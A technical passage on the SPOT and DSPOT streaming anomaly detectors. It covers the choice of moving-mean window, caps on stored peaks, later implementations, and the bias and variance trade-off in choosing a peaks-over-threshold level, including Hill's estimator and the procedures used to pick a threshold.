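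The 2017 paper has no such test for DSPOT. The heading of its accuracy experiment covers both algorithms, but the experiment used only SPOT, on Gaussian noise without drift. For streams with drift, the paper reports speed and memory. With d = 50, DSPOT took 391 microseconds per value on average, about a tenth more than SPOT, and stored 2.02% of the stream.

### What a moving mean repairs, and how to choose d

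Subtracting the mean corrects only the level. DSPOT still assumes that the differences all come from one distribution, so a change in their spread changes the alarm rate. For Gaussian differences and q = 0.0001, the alarm level z_q is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation doubles, the same level is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the alarm rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 32 until new peaks raise z_q. If the standard deviation halves, alarms practically stop. The usual fix is to divide each difference by a forecast of the spread.

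The subtraction also doesn't remove changes in the shape of the tail, as in the magnetic-field series, or patterns in the timing of spikes. For example, a server's load may jump during a nightly backup, so that all the readings above z_q fall within the same hour of the day. A forecast of 1 in 10,000 is then correct on average, but the rate is 1 in 417 during that hour and zero for the rest of the day.

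Even for the level, the result depends on d. If the level rises by b per reading, the mean of the last d readings lags behind it by b(d + 1)/2, and every difference is too large by that amount. With z_q = 8.3 and d = 50, a steady rise of 0.33 per reading is enough to keep the alarm on by itself. With d = 5, the rise would have to be 2.8 per reading. A short window therefore reduces false alarms from harmless drift, but it hides a slow leak or a gradually overheating bearing, because the fault becomes part of the mean. A long window detects slow faults but raises more false alarms on harmless drift. The user cannot tell from the data alone whether a given rise is a fault or harmless drift, and so has to know how fast the stream normally moves.

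A short window also makes the reference noisier. If the noise is independent between readings, the variance of the differences is 1 + 1/d times that of the noise, so their standard deviation is 5% higher than that of the noise at d = 10 and 41% higher at d = 1.

Cycles are harder to remove than trends. For a smooth daily cycle, a window one hundredth of a day long leaves about 3% of the swing in the differences, and a window a tenth of a day long leaves 31%. A full-day window leaves the whole swing, since the mean over a complete cycle is constant. A half-day window is worse than no subtraction, because its mean lags the cycle by a quarter of a day and the differences swing 19% more than the original stream. At one reading a minute, a window much longer than 60 readings (an hour) therefore leaves a noticeable cycle.

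The 2017 paper uses d = 450, 10 and 50 in its three DSPOT experiments and gives no rule for choosing d. Judging from the arithmetic, d should be several times longer than the anomalies of interest but much shorter than any regular cycle. When an anomaly can last as long as an ordinary swing, no value of d separates the two.

### Forgetting old peaks

Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the last k peaks as an easy remedy for the magnetic-field problem. They propose the same cap for saving memory, and expect no loss of accuracy if k is large.

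With u at the 98% quantile, DSPOT would have stored roughly 160 upper peaks by minute 8,000, so libspot's usual cap of 200 would not have helped, because it would not yet have removed any. New peaks push out old ones, and upward peaks became rarer after the change, which would have delayed the replacement further. A capped list is replaced quickly when the tail grows heavier, but old peaks stay longest when it grows lighter, which is when they do the most harm.

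A cap of 50 would have reacted sooner, but with less data for each fit. For an exponential tail in which one peak in 200 passes z_q, the standard error of the distance from u to z_q is, by standard large-sample theory, about 27% with 50 peaks and 14% with 200. Without a cap, this error shrinks as the stream goes on, but with one it stops shrinking once the cap is reached. Choosing k therefore requires a guess about how long the tail will keep its shape. It involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as choosing u, because old peaks bias the fit after a change and discarding them makes it noisier.

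Dropping the peaks is also not enough if N_u and n keep their full history, as they do in libspot. If exceedances stopped, N_u/n would halve only once the stream had doubled in length, and for an exponential tail that would lower z_q by just 0.69σ. A more consistent design would compute the counts and the peaks from the same stretch of recent readings, but it would need a rule for when that stretch has too few peaks to fit.

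### Later versions

libspot has no built-in DSPOT. Its documentation advises users to put SPOT behind a model that captures the drift, and the guide on drifting data from libspot gives two recipes, tried on the voltage in a household's power records. One subtracts the previous reading, and the other subtracts a 30-minute moving average. The detector in StreamAD is closer to DSPOT but changes what goes into the mean.

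| Version | Reference level | Includes the current reading? | Includes past alarms? | Peaks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPOT (2017) | Mean of last d normal values | No | No | All |
| libspot guide, first recipe | Previous reading | No | Yes | Latest 5,000 |
| libspot guide, second recipe | Mean of 30 readings | Yes | Yes | Latest 10,000 |
| StreamAD | Mean of 20 readings | Yes | Yes | 20 largest |

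Including the current reading in the mean has little effect. It shrinks every difference by the same factor, 19/20 for a window of 20, and calibrating on the shrunken differences corrects for this. Including past alarms matters more. It prevents the endless alarm, because the mean eventually reaches any new level, but each spike then distorts the mean for later readings. A spike of 100 in a 20-reading window raises the mean by 5 for the next 19 readings, which can hide a second spike or trigger an alarm on the lower side.

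Subtracting the previous reading goes furthest in this direction. A permanent step gives only one large difference, so the alarm sounds once, however long the stream stays at its new level. A brief spike gives two large differences, one up and one down. A slow rise barely shows in the differences.

The two libspot recipes also use different risks on the same voltage series, 10^−7 for the differences and 10^−6 for the moving average. At one reading a minute, that means one false alarm about every 19 years for the differences and about every two years for the moving average. Both fits use 500,000 readings, nearly a year of data, which is about twenty times too short to check the lower risk directly. The guide justifies the low q by the amount of data but doesn't explain the tenfold difference.

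StreamAD also requires, independently of q, that a reading differ from its moving mean by at least 1% before it raises an alarm. On a 240-volt supply, a deviation of less than 2.4 volts never counts as an anomaly, however improbable it is. This prevents trivial alarms on very steady streams, but it makes the alarm rate depend on the units, so the same temperature series can give different alarms in Celsius and in kelvin.

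Siffer, Termier and colleagues (2020), in *Netspot*, built a network intrusion detector on SPOT. They present it as a module for a larger monitoring system, with few settings and the speed of rule-based detectors, and report that it detects real attacks. The program computes statistics such as the share of SYN packets at regular intervals and runs a separate copy of SPOT on each one (*A simple IDS with statistical learning*, netspot documentation). The defaults, listed on the site that hosts libspot's documentation, include a window depth of 50, q = 0.0001, 1,000 calibration values, u at the 98% quantile and a cap of 200 peaks.

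With the default settings and one reading a second, calibration lasts about 17 minutes and yields 20 peaks. The window covers 50 seconds, so an attack that builds up over several minutes may disappear into the mean. The 200 retained peaks cover just under three hours, so older peaks no longer affect the fit. Even a correct alarm level produces nearly nine false alarms a day for each statistic, or about 86 for a network with ten monitored statistics. At this reading rate, q probably needs to be 10^−6 or lower, which means extrapolating much further from the 200 peaks.

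### SPOT on a forecaster's errors

DSPOT's moving mean is a crude forecast of the next value, and X − M is its error. Many systems therefore replace the mean with a better forecaster and run SPOT on the errors. A model that has learned the daily cycle can remove it without anyone having to choose d. It can also use other sensors, so that a jump in a pump's pressure counts as normal just after someone opens a valve. This approach works only if the errors have a stable distribution, which a forecaster that is accurate on average does not guarantee.

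The calibration errors must come from data the forecaster was not trained on, because its errors on training data are usually smaller than its errors in use. If the errors are Gaussian and 1.5 times as large in use as in calibration, they exceed an alarm level set for 1 in 10,000 readings about once in 150. DSPOT also keeps flagged values out of its moving average, whereas a learned forecaster takes them as inputs unless someone builds in the same protection.

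The 2026 system in *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* is an example. For each sensor it forecasts a Gaussian distribution for the next reading, with mean μ and variance v, from 30-reading windows shifted back by up to seven readings. An anomalous value can therefore affect forecasts up to 37 readings later. The system scores each new reading x by its negative log-likelihood,

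s = ½ ln(2πv) + (x − μ)²/(2v),

averages the scores over all sensors, and passes the average to SPOT. Averaging gave an F1 score about half a point higher than taking the largest score, which was more sensitive to noisy spikes in single sensors. Averaging also dilutes a fault that affects only one sensor, so this choice decides what kind of anomaly SPOT can find before q comes into play.

The score also changes the tail, because squaring an error doubles its shape parameter. Errors with ξ = 0.2 have squares with ξ = 0.4, which makes the alarm level more sensitive to mistakes in the fit. The first term also raises the score when the forecast is uncertain, even if the reading matches it exactly. A hundredfold increase in v adds 2.3 to a sensor's score, as much as an error of 2.1 standard deviations. Some of the peaks that SPOT fits may therefore come from uncertain forecasts instead of unusual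 readings.

The system's optional scaling factor for z_q is 1.0 on every dataset in its published settings, so the reported results use SPOT's level unchanged. Changing the factor can make the real risk differ greatly from q.

The exponential fit from the hand-worked batch has u = 10, σ = 2 and z_q = 20.6 for q = 0.0001. Multiplying z_q by 0.9 gives 18.5, which readings exceed with probability 0.00028, nearly three times the stated risk. For the fit with ξ = 0.2 and the same σ, the same factor raises the risk only to 0.00017. The effect also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change which readings are unusual, but a factor of 1.1 would then raise the alarm level by 12 instead of 2.

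Log-likelihood scores make this worse because they can be negative. The 2026 system rescales each sensor by its range in the training data, so a confident forecast has a tiny variance and an ordinary reading can score about −3. If z_q is negative, multiplying it by a factor above 1 to reduce alarms lowers the threshold and increases them.

Choosing the factor well requires labelled anomalies, but much of SPOT's appeal is that it works without labels. Once someone has tuned the factor, the q in a paper or configuration file no longer gives the expected false-alarm rate, because many pairs of q and the factor produce the same alarm level. Putting the level actually in use back into the tail formula gives the probability to report instead. The *API* of libspot has a function, `spot_probability`, that returns the fitted probability of exceeding any level in the tail.

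## Why the threshold trades bias against variance

SPOT and DSPOT both treat the top 2% of a calibration batch as the tail. A different share would give a different alarm level for the same data and q, because the threshold u affects both the variance and the bias of the forecast. A high u leaves few excesses, so the estimates of ξ and σ depend heavily on which values the batch happened to contain. This variance shrinks as data accumulate. A low u brings in values from the body of the distribution, where the GPD may fit poorly. The resulting bias remains however long the stream runs. Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation*, call the choice of threshold the main difficulty in applying the theory.

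### Variance: what 20 peaks can tell

Suppose first that the excesses are independent and follow a GPD exactly. For large samples and ξ above −1/2, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape then has a standard error of

(1 + ξ)/√N_u.

With 20 peaks and ξ = 0.2, the standard error of ξ is 1.2/4.47 ≈ 0.27, which is larger than ξ itself. The earlier calibration batch had u = 10, σ = 2, ξ = 0.2 and q = 0.0001, which gave an alarm level of 28.9. If σ stays at 2, lowering ξ by one standard error to −0.07 reduces the alarm level to about 19, and raising ξ by the same amount to 0.47 increases it to about 57. After 15,000 values, SPOT has about 300 peaks and the standard error of ξ is 0.07. Changing ξ by one standard error in each direction then gives alarm levels of about 25 and 34.

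Holding σ fixed overstates the range. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2017) gives the large-sample covariance matrix of the two estimates:

- variance of ξ: (1 + ξ)²/N_u
- variance of σ: 2σ²(1 + ξ)/N_u
- covariance: −σ(1 + ξ)/N_u

The covariance between the estimates of ξ and σ is negative because a GPD can fit a few large excesses with either a heavier tail or a larger scale, so a sample that raises one estimate tends to lower the other. At ξ = 0.2 the correlation is −0.65. When the estimate of ξ is one standard error too high, the estimate of σ is too low by σ/√N_u on average, which is 0.45 for 20 peaks. With that adjustment, the alarm level ranges from about 21 to 46 for 20 peaks and from about 26 to 32 for 300.

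The same compensation appears in real data. In their 2026 review of threshold selection, Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to summer rainfall at Padova above many thresholds. Raising the threshold from the 80% to the 97% quantile increased the estimated shape from 0.08 to 0.24, but the 100-year return level only rose from about 110 to 125 millimetres.

The compensation weakens as the forecast reaches further out. Write L for ln(N_u/(qn)), which measures how far the alarm level lies beyond u. For small ξ, the distance from u to z_q is roughly σ(L + ξL²/2), so an error in σ grows in proportion to L and an error in ξ in proportion to L². Applying the covariance matrix to the hand-worked batch gives these standard errors for the alarm level:

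| Risk q | z_q | Standard error, 20 peaks | Standard error, 300 peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.000001 | 72.5 | 96 | 25 |

Twenty peaks are enough for a rough one-in-a-thousand level and useless for a one-in-a-million level.

The table also shows why "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" is a bad way to report an alarm level. For q = 0.0001 and 20 peaks, it gives an interval from about 4 to 53. The lower end is impossible because it is below u, which one value in 50 exceeds, while the alarm level is exceeded by only one in 10,000. The uncertainty is much larger above the estimate than below it. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, recommend intervals based on the profile likelihood, which measures how well the data support each possible level. They used 38 years of daily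 rainfall at Maiquetía, on the Venezuelan coast, with 142 values above 27 millimetres. Their estimate for the median of the largest daily total in 50 years was 148 millimetres, with a 95% interval from 109 to 247, so the upper end is two and a half times as far from the estimate as the lower end.

Small samples also add bias, even when the GPD is exactly right. In 13,000 simulations with 20 to 50 excesses, the same paper found that the estimated shape tends to fall below the true one and the estimated scale above it. The two errors partly cancel, but forecasts far into the tail still tend to be too low. A very high threshold leaves few excesses, so it replaces the bias from a wrong curve with bias from a small sample.

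### Bias: a Gaussian tail with unlimited data

If the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution and are so plentiful that sampling error vanishes, the only error left is the bias from fitting the wrong curve. The true alarm levels are 3.09 for q = 0.001, 3.72 for q = 0.0001 and 4.75 for q = 0.000001.

The simplest fit matches the mean and variance of the excesses. For Gaussian values above u, let λ be the density at u divided by the probability of exceeding u. The mean excess is then m = λ − u, and the variance of the excesses is s² = 1 − λm. The method-of-moments formulas given for libspot turn these into a shape and a scale. With u at the 98% quantile, the steps are:

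1. u = 2.054, where the density is 0.0484, so λ = 0.0484/0.02 = 2.421.
2. m = 0.367 and s² = 1 − 2.421 × 0.367 = 0.111.
3. m²/s² = 1.213, so ξ = ½(1 − 1.213) = −0.106 and σ = ½ × 0.367 × (1 + 1.213) = 0.406.
4. For q = 0.000001, z_q = 2.054 + (0.406/0.106)(1 − 0.00005^0.106) = 4.54.

A Gaussian value exceeds 4.54 with probability 2.8 in a million, nearly three times the requested risk. The next table repeats the calculation for three thresholds.

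| u at quantile | ξ | σ | z_q, q = 0.001 | z_q, q = 0.0001 | z_q, q = 0.000001 | Real risk at the last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.163 | 0.550 | 3.07 | 3.57 | 4.15 | 17 in a million |
| 98% | −0.106 | 0.406 | 3.10 | 3.70 | 4.54 | 2.8 in a million |
| 99.8% | −0.072 | 0.313 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.71 | 1.2 in a million |
| True level | | | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.75 | 1 in a million |

The threshold hardly matters at q = 0.001, where all three fits are within 1% of the truth. At q = 0.000001, the 90% threshold produces 17 times as many alarms as intended. The tail fitted above that threshold also ends at 4.67, although about 1.5 values in a million lie beyond that point.

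SPOT uses maximum likelihood, which does somewhat better here. On the same tail, it estimates the one-in-a-million level at about 4.3 with u at the 90% quantile and about 4.6 with u at the 98% quantile. The thresholds still rank in the same order.

The sign of the error depends on the distribution. For a standard lognormal variable, matching moments above the 90% quantile gives ξ = 0.24 and a one-in-a-million level of 137, but the true level is 116. An alarm set at 137 goes off less than half as often as it should and misses some real anomalies.

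### The best shape depends on the threshold

The Gaussian and lognormal distributions both have a limiting shape of zero, but the shapes fitted above were clearly negative for the Gaussian and clearly positive for the lognormal. Extreme value theorists explain this with the penultimate approximation. At any finite threshold, a GPD usually describes the excesses better with a shape other than the limiting one.

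The reason lies in the reciprocal hazard, r(x) = P(X > x)/f(x), where f is the density. It is a local scale, roughly the extra height over which the chance of exceeding a level falls by a factor of e. For an exponential tail r is constant, and for a GPD it is a straight line with slope ξ, as threshold stability implies. For most distributions r curves, and its slope approaches a constant only far into the tail. R. L. Smith showed in 1987 that using the slope at the threshold, r′(u), as the GPD's shape parameter generally gives a closer approximation than using the limiting slope.

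For a standard Gaussian, the slope r′(u) = u·r(u) − 1 is −0.27 at the 90% quantile, −0.15 at the 98% quantile and still −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level. It approaches zero so slowly that no realistic sample reaches the limit. According to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019), the error for the largest of n Gaussian values shrinks like 1/ln n with the limiting shape and like 1/(ln n)² with the penultimate one. Going from a thousand values to a million doubles ln n, so the first error only halves.

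It would therefore be a mistake to fix ξ = 0 for Gaussian data on the grounds that theory gives that limit. An exponential fit with the correct mean excess above the 98% quantile puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.69, which a Gaussian value exceeds about six times in a billion. The negative shape differs from the theoretical limit, but it gave 4.54, which is much closer to the true level of 4.75.

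The slope r′(u) describes the tail just above u, whereas a fit averages over everything above it. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs by maximum likelihood to ten million Gaussian exceedances of each of the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles. The fitted shapes were −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088, compared with penultimate values of −0.270, −0.203 and −0.127. Sample size affects the fit because a negative shape sets an upper limit, which maximum likelihood has to place above the largest observation. The largest of ten million exceedances of the 90% quantile is typically about 5.6, so the fitted distribution cannot end at 4.67 as the moment-matched one did.

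An apparent upper limit may thus be a product of the threshold. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) makes this point about human lifespans. Under a model of lifetimes whose limiting shape is zero, a GPD with a negative shape fits excesses over a moderately high age better, which implies a finite maximum that the model doesn't have.

In the same 2026 review, Belzile and Davison measured the bias closer to the data by estimating the 0.999 quantile of several distributions from a million exceedances, enough to make sampling error negligible. The table gives the percentage error for some of these distributions.

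| Distribution | Limiting shape | Fitted shape, u at 80% and 99% | Error, u at 80% | u at 90% | u at 95% | u at 99% | Error with the limiting shape, u at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0 | −0.04, −0.01 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +4.8 |
| Lognormal | 0 | 0.28, 0.22 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −40.6 |
| Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom | 0.17 | 0.06, 0.14 | −2.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +16.5 |
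| Burr | 0.5 | 0.47, 0.50 | −3.7 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Loggamma | 1 | 1.17, 1.11 | +11.2 | +5.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −40.1 |

With a fitted shape, most errors stay below 4% even at the 80% threshold. Loggamma is the exception in this selection because it converges slowly. These small errors are reassuring only for moderate risks. A million exceedances of the 80% quantile include about 5,000 values above the 0.999 quantile, so the fit has data on both sides of its target. In the Gaussian example, the same kind of fit goes wrong three orders of magnitude further out. Belzile and Davison explained in 2020 that this happens because far extrapolation assumes threshold stability at a level where it does not yet hold.

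### Where the two errors cross

At a fixed threshold, more data increases the number of exceedances N_u, which reduces the variance but not the bias. The best threshold therefore depends on how much data there is. The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Its square root is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth.

For the Gaussian case, the table below gives the typical error in estimating the one-in-a-million level, whose true value is 4.75. This error combines the bias from the moment-matched fits with the standard error from the covariance matrix given earlier.

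| Values seen | u at 90% | u at 98% | u at 99.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.57 | only 2 peaks |
| 15,000 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 200,000 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 values, the 90% threshold is best despite its large bias, because the 100 peaks above it constrain the fit much better than the 20 above the 98% threshold. The 98% threshold becomes best at about 6,000 values, and the 99.8% threshold at about 165,000. These sample sizes are rough, because the large-sample formula is crude for 20 peaks and because maximum likelihood has a smaller bias at the 90% quantile, which would keep that threshold best up to a larger sample size.

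The risk q also changes how many values are needed before a higher threshold becomes more accurate. At q = 0.001, the 90% threshold sets the alarm level only about 0.025 too low, so its extra peaks make it more accurate than the 98% threshold until roughly 20,000 values instead of 6,000. By then, the typical error with either threshold is below 2% of the level. A threshold that suits one q can therefore be poor for another on the same stream.

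### Hill's estimator and the best number of exceedances

For heavy tails, the trade-off has an exact solution, at least on paper. It uses an estimator of ξ that Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. If the tail above u is a pure power law, a value above u exceeds x with probability (x/u)^(−1/ξ). The logarithm of the ratio X/u then follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so averaging the logarithms estimates the shape. With k exceedances, and u set at the next largest value,

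H = (1/k) · [sum of ln(X_i/u) over the k largest values].

Weissman's formula then gives the alarm level as z_q = u(k/(nq))^H.

In large samples, Hill's estimate H has a standard error of ξ/√k. For k = 20 peaks and ξ = 0.2 that is 0.045, about a sixth of the GPD's 0.27. Hill's estimator is more precise because it assumes that σ = ξu, so it has only one parameter to estimate. The hand-worked batch happens to satisfy this condition, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. One standard error either way gives alarm levels from about 23 to 37 with Hill's estimator, compared with 21 to 46 with the GPD.

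The assumption is fragile because it depends on where zero lies. Adding 90 to every value in the batch raises u to 100 but leaves the excesses unchanged, so a GPD fit moves the alarm level up by 90, to 118.9. Hill's estimate of the shape, however, drops from 0.2 to about 0.024, and its alarm level becomes about 114. Hill's estimator also always returns a positive shape, so it cannot describe a Gaussian or bounded tail.

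Its simplicity makes the optimum easy to derive. Let U(t) be the level that one value in t exceeds. For a pure power law, U(t) = Ct^ξ. Real tails deviate from this, and a common model for the deviation is

U(t) ≈ Ct^ξ(1 + (ξβ/ρ)t^ρ), with ρ < 0.

At the level U(t), the apparent shape, meaning the slope of ln U against ln t, is approximately ξ + A(t), where A(t) = ξβt^ρ. The constant β sets the size of the deviation, and ρ sets how quickly it shrinks as t grows. With k exceedances, the threshold is at t = n/k. Hill's estimator averages the deviation over everything beyond the threshold, which gives a bias of A(n/k)/(1 − ρ).

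Adding its square to the variance gives

MSE(k) = ξ²/k + ξ²β²(n/k)^(2ρ)/(1 − ρ)².

Both terms contain ξ², so the shape has no influence on the best k. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k² = −2ρβ²n^(2ρ)k^(−2ρ−1)/(1 − ρ)²,

and solving for k,

k = [(1 − ρ)²n^(−2ρ)/(−2ρβ²)]^(1/(1−2ρ)).

Schneider, Krajina and Krivobokova (2019) state an equivalent result in *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* and add that, in the large-sample limit, the same k also minimises the relative error of the estimated quantile. In their finite-sample simulations, a slightly different k tended to give better quantile estimates.

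For ρ = −1 and β = 1, the formula reduces to k = (2n²)^(1/3), and the best fraction is (2/n)^(1/3). The Burr distribution with survival function 1/(1 + x^(1/ξ)) has these values of ρ and β, and its U(t) is (t − 1)^ξ. The table compares the best k with a fixed 2% of n, giving typical errors in ξ as a percentage of ξ.

| n | Best k | Best fraction | Error at best k | k at 2% | Error at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
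| 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% | 10.9% | 20 | 22.4% |
| 10,000 | 585 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 200 | 7.1% |
| 100,000 | 2,714 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 12,599 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 58,480 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 200,000 | 1.0% |

As the sample grows, the best number of exceedances rises but makes up a smaller fraction of the data. At the optimum, the variance is −2ρ times the squared bias, which is twice the squared bias here because ρ = −1. Some bias therefore remains at the optimum, and a forecaster who raises the threshold until no bias is visible has set it too high.

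Other distributions have other values of ρ, which Bücher and Zhou (2018) tabulate in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*. They also show that the best k grows like n^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)) for GPD fits by maximum likelihood, so the pattern extends beyond Hill's estimator.

| Distribution | ρ | Best k grows like | Error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPD | −∞ | n | n^(−1/2) |
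| Fréchet | −1 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | −1/2 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom | −1/3 | n^(2/5) | n^(−1/5) |

If the data follow a GPD exactly, the threshold introduces no bias, so every value is useful. For normal, gamma and most Weibull distributions, ρ = 0 and the deviation from the GPD dies out more slowly than any power of t. Two popular rules of thumb are to use √n exceedances, which has the right growth rate only for ρ = −1/2, and to use the top 10% of the data, which has it only for exact GPD data. Schneider and colleagues note that neither rule has a theoretical justification or makes any use of the data.

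In practice, ρ and β are unknown. Estimating them requires a choice of k, which is what the formula was meant to provide, and Belzile and Davison describe such second-order quantities as extremely difficult to estimate. The trade-off does not depend on the power-law form of the deviation. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) splits the error of Hill's estimator into bias and variance for finite samples, assuming only independent data and a tail that behaves like a power law in the limit.

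Another option is to model the deviation and subtract it. Beirlant and colleagues report that such an estimator removes the leading bias but has ((1 − ρ)/ρ)² times the variance of Hill's, or four times at ρ = −1 and nine times at ρ = −1/2. In the Burr example with 1,000 values, the corrected estimator would need more than about 336 exceedances to beat Hill's estimator at its best k. That is a third of the data, and the correction would have to stay accurate that far into the body of the distribution.

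### Is 98% a good rule?

In the SPOT paper, Siffer and colleagues correctly state that a higher threshold u lowers the bias and raises the variance, but they call the exact value of u "not paramount".

The calculations support using the top 2% of values, but only over a limited range of sample sizes. In the Burr example, 2% is exactly the best fraction at 250,000 values and is nearly the best between 100,000 and a million. For the Fréchet distribution, where β = ½, it is exactly the best at a million. The accuracy test, which required little extrapolation, also used a favourable case. With Gaussian data and q = 0.001, the 98% threshold has a bias of only 0.2%, so the test provides little evidence that the choice of threshold is unimportant in general.

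SPOT is weakest right after calibration. A batch of 1,000 values leaves 20 peaks, roughly the minimum Belzile and Davison suggest for a fit, and the smallest batch in the accuracy test, with 300 values, leaves six. With so few peaks, the typical error in ξ in the Burr example is twice what it could be. Starting at the 90% quantile would leave 100 peaks from 1,000 values, and would be the better choice for Gaussian data even when estimating a one-in-a-million level.

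The second problem arises with long streams and small risks, where the variance becomes negligible but the bias remains. For a Gaussian stream and q = 0.000001, the bias at the 98% threshold exceeds the standard error after about 54,000 values, or 15 hours at one reading a second. As the stream continues, SPOT's alarm level would settle at nearly three times the intended risk with the moment-matched fit, and somewhat more than twice with maximum likelihood, even if SPOT kept every peak.

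Belzile and Davison call fixed proportions inappropriate for this reason and recommend smaller fractions for larger samples. A streaming algorithm could follow that advice with little computation and no new data. To raise u by some amount, it would delete the stored excesses smaller than that amount, subtract the amount from the rest and reduce N_u to match. It could not lower u later, because SPOT has already discarded the values at or below it. An implementation that has to guess should therefore start with a low threshold and raise it as peaks accumulate.

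Some later systems let the user choose the threshold. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* lists the initial quantile level as a setting beside q. Users who tune the two separately may miss that a level that works at q = 0.001 can be far too low at q = 0.000001, because labelled test data rarely contain enough ordinary values to show the problem.

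## Procedures for choosing a fixed threshold

The formula for the best number of exceedances needs two quantities, ρ and β, that are very hard to estimate, so in practice forecasters fit the tail above many thresholds and compare the results. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of making the comparison. Most choose one threshold from a grid of candidates, usually sample quantiles. The grid in their rainfall example has 40 candidates, from the 80% to the 99.5% quantile in steps of half a percentage point.

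Choosing the lowest and highest thresholds in the grid takes judgement. A GPD with a shape above −1 has a density that falls steadily from the threshold upwards, so no candidate should lie below the peak of the histogram. The highest candidate must leave enough excesses to fit. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2016), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, quote a rule of 50, while Belzile and Davison's minimum is 20. With 1,000 values, the highest candidate would be the 95% quantile under the rule of 50 and the 98% quantile under the minimum of 20.

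### Plots

The mean excess plot needs no fitting. For each candidate v, the forecaster averages the excesses over v and plots the average against v. If the excesses over u follow a GPD with ξ below 1, threshold stability makes the mean excess at any higher v equal to

(σ_u + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The rule is to take the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight.

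For the hand-worked batch, with u = 10, σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2, the mean excess line rises from 2.5 at v = 10 to 3.5 at v = 14. But only about four of the 20 excesses go past 14, and their average has a standard error of about 2.3, so noise hides the rise. The plot is least reliable at its right-hand end, where the GPD should fit best. Langousis and colleagues automated the rule in 2016 by fitting a weighted straight line from each candidate threshold upwards and keeping the candidate with the smallest weighted squared error. On Belzile and Davison's rainfall data, this method selected the lowest candidate, although the fitted line ran below every point above 40 millimetres.

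The shape stability plot relies on the fact that the shape parameter ξ stays constant above any threshold where the GPD holds. The forecaster fits a GPD to the excesses over each candidate threshold and plots the estimates of ξ with their confidence intervals. The forecaster then usually chooses the lowest candidate whose estimate lies inside the intervals at all higher candidates.

This check is too lenient, because the fits share data. If 100 values exceed one candidate and 80 exceed the next, the second fit reuses 80 of the first fit's 100 observations. J. L. Wadsworth worked out the consequence in 2016, and Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2024), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, set out the result. When the GPD holds above both thresholds, the covariance of the two estimates equals the variance of the one at the lower threshold. The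 difference between them therefore has a variance of

Var(ξ at the higher threshold) − Var(ξ at the lower threshold).

With ξ = 0.2, the shape estimates at the two thresholds have standard errors of 0.12 and 0.134, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.06. The 95% interval at the higher threshold extends 0.26 to either side, so a jump of four standard deviations between neighbouring thresholds would still pass. Belzile and Davison found that an automated version of the rule picks very low thresholds unless the shape changes strongly with the threshold.

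Wadsworth's method divides each difference between neighbouring estimates by its standard deviation. Where the GPD holds, the results should be independent standard normal variables, and the method uses a likelihood-ratio test to find the candidate threshold at which this pattern begins. It accounts for the data that neighbouring estimates share, but it relies on large-sample formulas. The estimated variance of a difference can be negative, and in Belzile and Davison's simulations the method returned no threshold a third of the time. Murphy and colleagues found that the published code failed systematically for shape parameters below about −0.05.

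A Hill plot shows Hill's estimate of the shape against the number of exceedances k, preferably on a logarithmic axis. The forecaster looks for a flat stretch and takes k from it. The method assumes a heavy tail, and the estimates behave much like a random walk as k changes, so flat stretches can appear by chance. Danielsson and colleagues automated the search in 2019. They compare each estimate of 1/ξ with those at the next few values of k, and choose the largest k for which 90% of those estimates lie within 0.3 of it. This rule too ignores the correlation between neighbouring estimates. On the rainfall data, it kept 54 exceedances when the search covered all the wet days and 20 when it covered only the largest 1,000.

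### Tests at each threshold

A goodness-of-fit test replaces visual judgment with a p-value. At each candidate threshold, the forecaster fits a GPD and applies the fitted distribution function to every excess. If the model is correct, the resulting values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far they depart from this, with extra weight near 0 and 1. Its distribution under a correct model depends on the shape parameter ξ, so the p-value has to come from simulation or a table.

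The hard part is turning a column of p-values into one threshold. Forty independent tests at the 5% level would reject a correct model twice on average. Bader (2016), in *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications*, combined the test with a correction for this, and published the procedure with Yan and Zhang in 2018. The correction, ForwardStop, goes through the candidates from the lowest up and computes

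D_j = −(1/j) · [sum of ln(1 − P_i) for i = 1 to j],

where P_i is the p-value at candidate i. It rejects every candidate up to the last one at which D_j is at most α, and the next candidate becomes the threshold. An invented set of p-values with α = 0.05 shows how it works:

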